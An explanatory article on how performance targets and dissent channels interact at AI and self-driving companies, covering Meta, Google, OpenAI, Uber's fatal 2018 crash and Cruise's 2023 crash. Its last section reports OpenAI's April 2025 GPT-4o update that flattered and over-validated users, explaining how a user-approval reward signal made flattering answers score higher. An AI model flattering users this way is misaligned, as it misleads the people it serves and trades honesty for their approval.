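# Performance targets and dissent channels in AI companies

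## How targets, pay and objections work in an AI company

A performance target, or key performance indicator (KPI), is a number a company uses to judge a team, project or executive. Typical targets in AI companies are daily users, revenue and release dates. These companies also have dissent channels, which are recognised ways for employees to object to a project, from talking to a manager to using an anonymous hotline. Targets and dissent channels conflict when an employee thinks a product is dangerous and the team can meet its target only by releasing it.

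Companies still make many of the decisions about the safety of their AI products, so it matters whether performance targets discourage people from pausing a project or reporting a danger. Disputes over this have become public at Uber, Cruise, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The disputes at OpenAI are unusually well documented, but this does not show that OpenAI behaves worse than the others.

### From a company goal to a bonus

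Some companies choose a north star metric, the one number that all staff should put first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo of 3 December 2026 that theirs would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman wanted staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Constantin does not mention any link between the metric and ratings or pay.

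A single engineer can't do much with a company-wide revenue target, so companies break it into smaller goals. Google does this with objectives and key results (OKRs). An objective is what a team wants to achieve, and key results are measurable milestones along the way. According to What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, an undated set of guidelines mostly from internal Google sources, large groups write high-level goals for everyone and more detailed ones for each subteam. An example of a good key result is "Improve daily sign-ups by 25 percent by May 1." Some goals are commitments, which teams must rearrange their other priorities to deliver in full and on schedule. A team that misses one must explain why and provide a postmortem, though the stated purpose is to learn, not to punish.

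Parts of this system fit safety work badly. Key results have to describe outcomes, and under the guidelines, words like "consult" and "analyze" are a sign of a badly written one. But much safety work is analysis, and its best outcome is often that nothing bad happens. When a team meets all its goals with staff to spare, senior managers also take this as a cue to move people elsewhere, which leaves little slack for unplanned problems. Some rules in the playbook partly offset these problems. Teams should add goals for any important activity that the existing ones leave out, and a team that cannot deliver a commitment must escalate promptly, even if the reason is that it disagrees with the goal.

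The Google guidelines do not mention pay. The investor John Doerr, who introduced Google to the method, advised separating goals from pay as much as possible, according to a reader's notes on his book *Measure What Matters*, because otherwise people "sandbag", meaning they aim low to be sure of succeeding. A missed target therefore need not automatically reduce anyone's bonus. Where targets do affect pay, they usually do so through a performance rating.

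Meta's ratings are the clearest public example. Angelo (2026), in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*, described Checkpoint, a system that Meta introduced for 2026 with two reviews and two bonus payments a year. Each rating carries a multiplier on the employee's base bonus, which WorldatWork's *Workspan Daily News Bytes for Jan. 16, 2026* (2026) gave as follows:

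| Rating | Expected share of staff | Multiplier on base bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% |
| Needs improvement | about 7% | 50% |
| Not meeting expectations | about 3% | 0% |

A small number of top performers can receive 300%. heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*, citing The Information, reported that when rating employees, Checkpoint can count the lines of code an engineer wrote with AI help and evaluate another 200 data points. Meta's ability to collect a figure doesn't show how much weight it carries in a review.

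Shares are the last link between targets and pay, and often the largest. Meta (2026) set out the terms for its top executives in its proxy statement, the yearly document in which a listed US company tells shareholders how it pays its executives. The board's pay committee considers an executive's performance assessment when it decides the size of a new share grant. The shares then vest (become the executive's property) in sixteen quarterly parts over four years, as long as the executive still works there. An executive who left after one year of vesting would forfeit three quarters of the grant. These terms are for executives, but the grants are part of a company-wide programme, and unvested equity of this kind is common across the industry.

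### Where the launch decision falls

The launch decision is the decision to release, delay or withdraw a product or model. A team works towards a date or a usage figure, the launch produces that figure, and the figure counts in the next performance review. Someone who delays a launch may therefore be delaying the main evidence for their own good rating. So it matters whether the people who decide on the launch share the target of the people who built the product.

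In 2025, Meta changed who decides whether a new feature can launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the new process, based on internal documents. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies that it has met those requirements. Human reviewers still look at some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides when to request it. According to the documents, up to 90% of risk assessments are automated.

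Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that few of the people who build Meta's products are privacy experts, and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy or give them a reason to prioritize it. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. The first assurance seems inconsistent with the documents, which show that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas including AI safety and risks to young people. However, the critics in the article were mostly former or anonymous employees predicting problems, and none pointed to a harmful launch that the old process would have stopped.

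### The multitask model

Krieger's complaint has a well-known counterpart in economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its opening example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

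For an engineer with two tasks, their pay formula becomes

w = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2

where w is pay, a is a fixed salary, x1 is measured product output and x2 is safety work. The terms b1 and b2 are the rewards for each unit of the two. The engineer chooses an amount of effort for the product, t1, and for safety, t2, at a personal cost C that rises faster and faster as the hours add up. A self-interested engineer adds effort to each task until the personal cost of a little more equals the reward for it.

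Suppose the company has no usable measure of safety work. It may have only opinions to go on, such as the testers' doubts before the ChatGPT update of April 2025, and opinions are hard to put in a bonus formula. Then b2 = 0, and the engineer does only as much safety work as they would do for nothing. If the company now raises b1, the engineer puts more effort into the product. Where the two tasks compete for effort, this makes each hour of safety work more tiring or harder to fit in, so the engineer does less of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that for a small rise in b1, safety effort changes at the rate

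−C12 / (C11·C22 − C12²)

C11 and C22 measure how quickly the cost of an additional hour on each task rises as the engineer does more of that task. C12 measures how much an hour on one task adds to the cost of an hour on the other. The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions about cost, so the sign of C12 determines how a bigger product bonus affects safety work. If the tasks compete, C12 is positive and safety work falls. If they do not affect each other, C12 is zero and safety work does not change. If they help each other, C12 is negative and safety work rises. An automated test suite that speeds up development and also catches dangerous failures could have this last effect.

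In the extreme case, the engineer cares only about total hours, and an hour on either task is equally tiring. Any positive b1 then leads the engineer to spend no time on the unrewarded task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the rest of the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof also assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so on a fixed wage they will do that much work and are willing to divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

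In less extreme cases the company's best choice is a reduced bonus:

b1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the values to the company of a little more product work and a little more safety work, r is the engineer's aversion to risk, and s² is the amount of random error in the product measure. The top line is the value of product work minus the value of the safety work it displaces. But B2 includes only benefits to the company, so it is small if most of the harm from an unsafe product would fall on outsiders and the company would never pay for it. A large product bonus can then be the profitable choice.

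The problem shrinks when engineers care about safety for its own sake, but it may not disappear. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case, in which an employee attends to private business during working hours until the value of a little more time on it equals b1. By the same reasoning, an engineer who values safety will do some safety work unpaid, but will do less as b1 rises, because each hour away from the product forfeits more pay. This result fails if the engineer treats a certain amount of safety work as a duty and will not trade it for any bonus on offer, or if the company finds a good measure of safety work and rewards it enough.

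A company can redesign the jobs instead. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first. An AI company could similarly set up a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks are hard to separate, since a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. Rules, such as compulsory approval before launch, can also partly replace pay incentives. By contrast, Meta's 2025 process moved risk judgements into the product teams and made human approval the exception.

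The model may apply only partly to AI companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so it fits a twice-yearly bonus better than shares that vest over four years. An engineer with a large shareholding might even want more safety work, if a scandal would hurt the share price. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from electronics sales forces and fast-food chains, which are very different from AI laboratories. Consistent with the theory, franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of additional sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no incentive pay on sales or profit.

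### An engineer's choice

The multitask model is about how people divide their effort, but raising a concern may take only an hour. The main drawback for the person who raises it is what happens afterwards. The following example and its probabilities are invented.

An engineer suspects that a model has a dangerous flaw shortly before its launch. Raising the concern will cost the engineer a $15,000 bonus. (With Meta's multipliers, a drop from "Excellent" to "Needs improvement" would cost that much for someone with a base bonus of about $23,000.) There is also a 2% chance that the engineer will lose the job and, with it, $1 million in unvested equity. That is an expected loss of $20,000, which brings the expected cost of speaking up to $35,000. The equity figure is plausible for the industry. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion.

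The concern is right with probability 0.3. If it is right, raising it changes the decision with probability 0.2. The engineer therefore has a 6% chance of preventing the harm, and speaking up is worthwhile only if

0.3 × 0.2 × V > $35,000

where V is what preventing the harm is worth to the engineer personally. V has to be at least about $583,000. The harm to the public could be many times larger than that and still not be worth $583,000 to one employee.

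Now suppose the engineer has a better channel, which changes the decision with probability 0.6. The threshold falls to about $194,000. If the company instead keeps the weak channel but removes the risk of dismissal, the cost of objecting falls to $15,000 and the threshold to $250,000. With these numbers, the better channel lowers the threshold slightly more than job security does. The ranking reverses if the risk of dismissal is 10%. The threshold then starts at about $1.9 million, and the better channel lowers it to about $639,000, while job security lowers it to $250,000.

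The sum leaves out several things. Many people would dread a small chance of losing $1 million more than a certain loss of $20,000, which raises the threshold. Staying silent can also hurt the engineer, through guilt or a fall in the value of their own shares after an accident, and this lowers it. No one in the engineer's position knows the probabilities, and interviews with AI workers are one of the few sources on how they judge them.

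### Who hears an objection, and what they can do

Dissent channels differ in who hears the objection, whether that person can halt a launch or a training run (stop authority), and how well the channel protects the objector from retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a worse rating. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual companies depart from it.

| Channel | Who hears the objection | Can they stop the project? | What protects the objector? |
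|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The objector's own manager | Sometimes, within the team | Company policy; the manager often influences the rating |
| Technical review | Safety, security or privacy specialists | Yes, if a launch needs their approval | For reviewers, finding problems is the job; others rely on company policy |
| Anonymous hotline | Compliance staff, lawyers or a contractor | Rarely; they investigate and report upwards | Secrecy, unless few people know the facts |
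| Opt-out (leave to move off a project and keep one's job) | A manager or the personnel department | Seldom; the project usually goes on with other staff | The company's promise |
| Petition | Senior executives and colleagues, often the press | Executives can, but need not | Numbers, though organisers stand out |
| Resignation | The employer, and the public if the person explains | Executives can, but the objector is gone | Dismissal is no longer a threat, but unvested equity is gone |
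| Outside disclosure | A regulator, legislator or journalist | A regulator may, if the law gives it that power | Whistleblower law, for certain subjects and recipients |

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving an organisation (exit) from trying to change it (voice). Resignation is exit, an opt-out is partial exit, and the other channels are voice. Someone who resigns and publicly explains why uses both.

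The easiest way to object is to talk to one's manager, but the manager often has the same target as the objector. Technical reviewers may have a different target and some authority to stop work, so it matters whether their approval is compulsory. A hotline protects the objector better than either, but it suits reports of misconduct more than engineering disputes, because an anonymous caller cannot easily argue about test results and the person who takes the call may not be able to judge them. Opting out of a project settles the employee's own conscience but may leave the project with one fewer sceptic.

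Collective objection works differently, because executives can dismiss one engineer much more easily than several hundred. Employees can object collectively without signing a petition. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a case in which staff pressure succeeded.

Outside disclosure matters most when internal channels have failed, but it also carries the greatest legal risk for the objector. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from OpenAI's dismissals that AI laboratories alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. An arrangement that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could loosen that control somewhat. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the alignment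 of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication. Staff may thus be able to raise concerns with someone who does not share their team's target, although the assessors' role as evaluators does not itself give them the power to stop a launch.

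## Self-driving cars at Uber and Cruise: launch milestones and internal warnings

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, an Uber manager had warned the head of the self-driving unit that its cars kept having collisions. In 2022, an anonymous employee of Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors (GM), wrote to a California regulator with concerns. Cruise had a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Both companies were under pressure to turn test cars into a business. There is more evidence on Uber because a federal agency investigated how the company ran its tests.

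### Uber's goals: miles and a ride for the chief executive

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. The company was losing large sums, and driverless cars could remove its biggest cost. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports, citing the New York Times, that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018.

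*Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reported from leaked documents that human drivers had to take over Uber's self-driving cars every 0.8 miles on average in one week of March 2017. Uber also counted the miles between takeovers that prevented harm or damage, and the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. A car that brakes hard in uncertain situations does badly on the "bad experience" measure, even if the braking occasionally saves a pedestrian.

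By late 2017, logging miles had become a goal in itself. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, which draws on half a dozen employees and internal documents, reports that Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with figures such as miles driven. Ryan Kelley, then a safety driver in Pittsburgh, said his team was under such pressure to log miles in December 2017 that managers discouraged bathroom breaks, because restarting a car could take up to an hour. Uber said its policy allowed short breaks as needed.

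Staff were also preparing for "Dara's ride", a demonstration for Khosrowshahi planned for around April 2018. Employees told Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, that ATG turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi. Managers wanted a smoother ride, with no more than one obvious mistake per demonstration, according to 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog commentary on Business Insider's investigation. The post suggests that the project's survival depended on the ride, since Khosrowshahi might have closed or sold the unit if he was disappointed.

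There is very little evidence on whether anyone's bonus depended on these goals. The one documented scheme did not reward miles. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, notes in a footnote that the operator in the Tempe car had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber said the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative. According to the reporting, managers wanted to impress the chief executive and promotions depended on loyalty to Meyhofer. It describes no bonus formula for managers, and nothing like Tesla's 2025 pay award for Elon Musk, which depends partly on the number of robotaxis in service.

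### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to log anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who now logged events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars and that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person.

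Putting one backup driver in each self-driving car instead of two doubled the miles that Uber could log with the same two drivers, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. One software engineer compared the change to having the driver watch a phone "10 to 15% of the time". Some employees raised safety concerns, and one safety driver sent Meyhofer a worried email.

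4brad found Uber's decision to drop the second operator odd, because self-driving programmes usually run short of cars before they run short of drivers. Dropping an operator speeds up testing only until the company can hire more people, so 4brad suspected that Uber was rushing to log miles before the demonstration. NTSB staffing figures fit that suspicion. At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators for 40 cars, enough for three pairs per car.

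### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information revealed the email that December. Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* quoted his main figures: "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February", and the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles.

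If both figures count the same incidents, the fleet drove about 210,000 miles in February, or more than 50,000 a week, up from just over 20,000 a week a year earlier. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote that backup drivers still had to take control every one to three miles. He also listed incidents that Uber had not investigated promptly, including one in which a car drove along a pavement.

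Miller blamed both the software and the operators. He thought the operators were poorly trained and said that those who repeatedly drove badly rarely lost their jobs. He called for a culture "rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018) and proposed putting a second person back in every car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). He left Uber the same month (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018).

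The email is one manager's account, though The Information checked its claims with current and former employees. Miller did not predict a death, and five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme. However, he had written directly to the people who ran it. They could have suspended tests while they looked into his figures, but the cars were still on the road on 18 March.

### What the safety board found

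The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, but takes her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The software works out that a collision is imminent, and holds back its brakes for one second |
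| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away; the car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Even if it had classified her correctly, it could not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers could have foreseen this problem, because the test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

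The one-second delay was deliberate. Test software often detects dangers that aren't there, and the delay gave false alarms time to clear and the operator time to take over. If the danger was real and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

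Because both of these safeguards were limited, the car depended on its operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have stopped in time. She had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB linked her inattention to automation complacency, the well-documented tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

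Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who did this, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, which gives some support to Miller's complaint about discipline.

ATG had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Uber had given one person both a task that is easy to measure, running tests, and one that is hard to measure, managing safety.

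The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### Did the targets cause the crash?

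The case is strongest for Uber's removal of the second operator. Uber said the change let it run more cars, and the NTSB concluded that it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second operator could have seen Herzberg, and the remaining operator would probably not have streamed a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, gave a different explanation. He wrote that Uber dropped the observer because testing was going so well, which he considered another case of complacency. If he was right, Uber might have made the same decision without any target for miles. Miller's figures make it hard to believe that testing was going well, but senior managers may still have thought so. Some employees told Business Insider that Meyhofer's progress reports to Khosrowshahi were sugar-coated.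 Pressure and overconfidence can also occur together, since a manager who needs more miles has a reason to believe good news about the cars.

The claim that Uber limited hard braking because of a demonstration is weaker. It comes from employees and from documents that Business Insider saw, whereas the NTSB attributes the one-second delay to false alarms. Kelley's experience suggests that Uber had a good reason to limit hard braking even without a demonstration. In December 2017 his car braked so violently for people on the pavement that he went to an emergency room. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that it could have safely removed the delay earlier. Uber did fix the radar conflict with Volvo's system within nine months by changing the frequency of its own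 radars, and a less hurried programme might have done that before relying on a single operator.

There is no evidence that a target caused the other failures. The software's inability to anticipate a jaywalker was an engineering weakness. Uber could have checked the videos of operators without giving up any test miles, so its failure to do so looks like poor supervision. The targets probably made a fatal crash more likely by putting more cars on the road with fewer people watching them, but the faults they exposed already existed.

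### Uber's changes and the end of its programme

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. According to the NTSB, each car again had two operators, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and a new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB also reported that Uber created a safety department under an experienced safety manager and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars.

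Staff also gained a new dissent channel called "concern reporting". Any ATG employee could use it to report a problem and request, though not order, a suspension of testing for safety reasons. This included the safety drivers, who were often the first to see a problem.

Accounts differ on whether staff felt safe using such a channel. In an internal survey in October 2018, 82% of ATG employees said they could report safety concerns without retaliation, 14% were neutral and 4% disagreed. But several of the ten current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider said that people who raised safety concerns or questioned decisions ended up on a "hit list", were criticized for their performance and then struggled to transfer to another team. Uber replied that a separate team handles transfers. The two accounts are compatible, because 4% of ATG's 1,100 employees is 44 people. The interviewees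 were probably unhappier than most, and some employees may not have trusted the survey enough to answer honestly.

Kelley's dismissal shows how hard it is to establish retaliation in a single case. When he and other drivers complained of headaches from the violent braking, the manager responsible for safety, Rob Shoup, allegedly said they were faking it, which Uber denies. Shoup then tried the car himself and took drivers off that route until engineers could fix the problem. Kelley reported the remark to the personnel department, and about a month later Uber dismissed him. He believes it was for raising safety concerns. Uber said he had let a car roll through a stop sign, failed to report it, and later admitted this and apologised. Kelley denied to Business Insider that the incident had happened and said Uber never showed him the video.

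At a staff meeting soon after Business Insider published its first investigation, an anonymous employee asked whether there was any truth in its account of a toxic culture. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* includes a transcript of the answers. Meyhofer called the article sensational and cited a survey score of 83% for trust. A source told the publication that this was actually the score for the unit's commitment to safety. Khosrowshahi also criticised the coverage, but conceded that "we have screwed up" and said that Uber was changing how it developed and tested its cars.

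The pressure to demonstrate progress soon returned. According to minutes of an internal meeting, Meyhofer's senior team was told "to demonstrate something very publicly in 2019". In 2020, another manager emailed Khosrowshahi a long warning, which Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* quoted from The Information. The manager wrote that the unit had made so little progress that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". After about $2.5 billion of spending, the car could not drive more than half a mile without a problem.

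Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, and now offers rides in other companies' self-driving cars. In 2023 it agreed to offer rides in Phoenix in cars from Waymo, Google's sister company. By April 2025 Uber was also offering Waymo rides in Austin and was about to add Atlanta, according to *Uber CEO* (Jones, 2025). Uber is putting 500 cars with sensors on the road to collect data for its self-driving partners, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

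### Cruise: a warning to the regulator and a crash

GM bought Cruise in 2016. Cruise planned to open a robotaxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2019, but postponed it. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at night in part of the city. GM told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025 and spoke of $50 billion a year by 2030.

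From 2022, Cruise employees could regularly sell vested shares in the company at a price based on an outside valuation. A delay in expansion could therefore cost them money even if it did not affect their bonuses.

In 2022 the commission also received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work at Cruise. According to press reports, the writer said that the cars regularly got stuck and blocked traffic. The writer also said that employees generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch to the public, but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected. No one at Uber claimed so directly that commercial expectations kept people quiet. The Cruise writer's claim remains an allegation, based on one anonymous person's view of what colleagues thought.

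In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

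Most of Cruise's trouble came from what it told people after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM and published its report in January 2024. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October, but the company's representatives did not mention it. They played a video of the crash and let it "speak for itself", though a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators. Executives had also been preoccupied with correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident.

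These findings give less reason to blame targets than the evidence from Uber does. The car misread the collision because of a software fault, and nothing published connects that fault to a launch date. The silence about the dragging is easier to connect to commercial pressure, because Cruise needed regulators' permission to keep expanding, but that connection is an inference. Quinn Emanuel attributed the silence to leadership and attitudes, not revenue goals or pay. The number of people who knew shows that knowledge of a serious fact can be widespread in a company without reaching the regulator, but not that anyone objected and was ignored.

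California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging of a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The following month GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

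## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: usage figures against testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before the launch, some of the company's testers had felt that something was off, but users in a trial had liked the update, and OpenAI released it.

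There are two main accounts of the decision. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account that November in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at the New York Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

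### Returning users become a measure of success

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track its hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. OpenAI had been a research organisation that judged its work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and some staff didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone's rating or bonus depended on this measure.

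Turley oversaw the April update. Engineers produced many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and others the old one, and compared how the two groups behaved. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

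The two accounts together give this picture of HH's results:

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Best of the candidates |
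| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model feels right in conversation | "Slightly off" |

The last check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", involved Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

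OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of its testers' impressions. It released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The Model Behavior team had found the fault and made its objection heard, but it had no authority to stop the launch. Neither account mentions any punishment of the testers, or anyone using OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, its formal procedure for reporting dangers.

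The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a team had identified the problem and was discussing it by name. Both could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. But overruling a warning about a known fault is a worse mistake than overruling a vague feeling, and OpenAI knew sycophancy was a fault. Fortune pointed out that the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already ruled it out.

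Four former US government technologists asked in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) who had authorised the release and what internal messages showed about the company's knowledge of the risk. Neither account names the person who made the decision.

### Why the model learned to flatter

OpenAI improves its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the higher-rated ones. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How the trained model behaves depends on how much weight each signal gets.

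The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified version of the calculation shows how that can happen:

R = (1 − w)·q + w·a

Here R is the total reward for a response, q is its score on the older signals, a is its score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user asks about a poor business idea. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for q and 0.5 for a, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total reward when w is zero (0.8 to 0.6), but the flattering answer does when w is one half (0.75 to 0.65). The ranking changes once w exceeds one third, even though the honest answer's q score is still 0.2 higher.

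OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, and it named other factors that may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

This cause helps explain why the A/B tests were so reassuring. They counted thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so HH scored well for the quality that training had just increased. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they weren't broad or deep enough to catch the problem, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not included their work in the launch process. Some AI experts found the gap astounding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, because OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy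 test in 2022.

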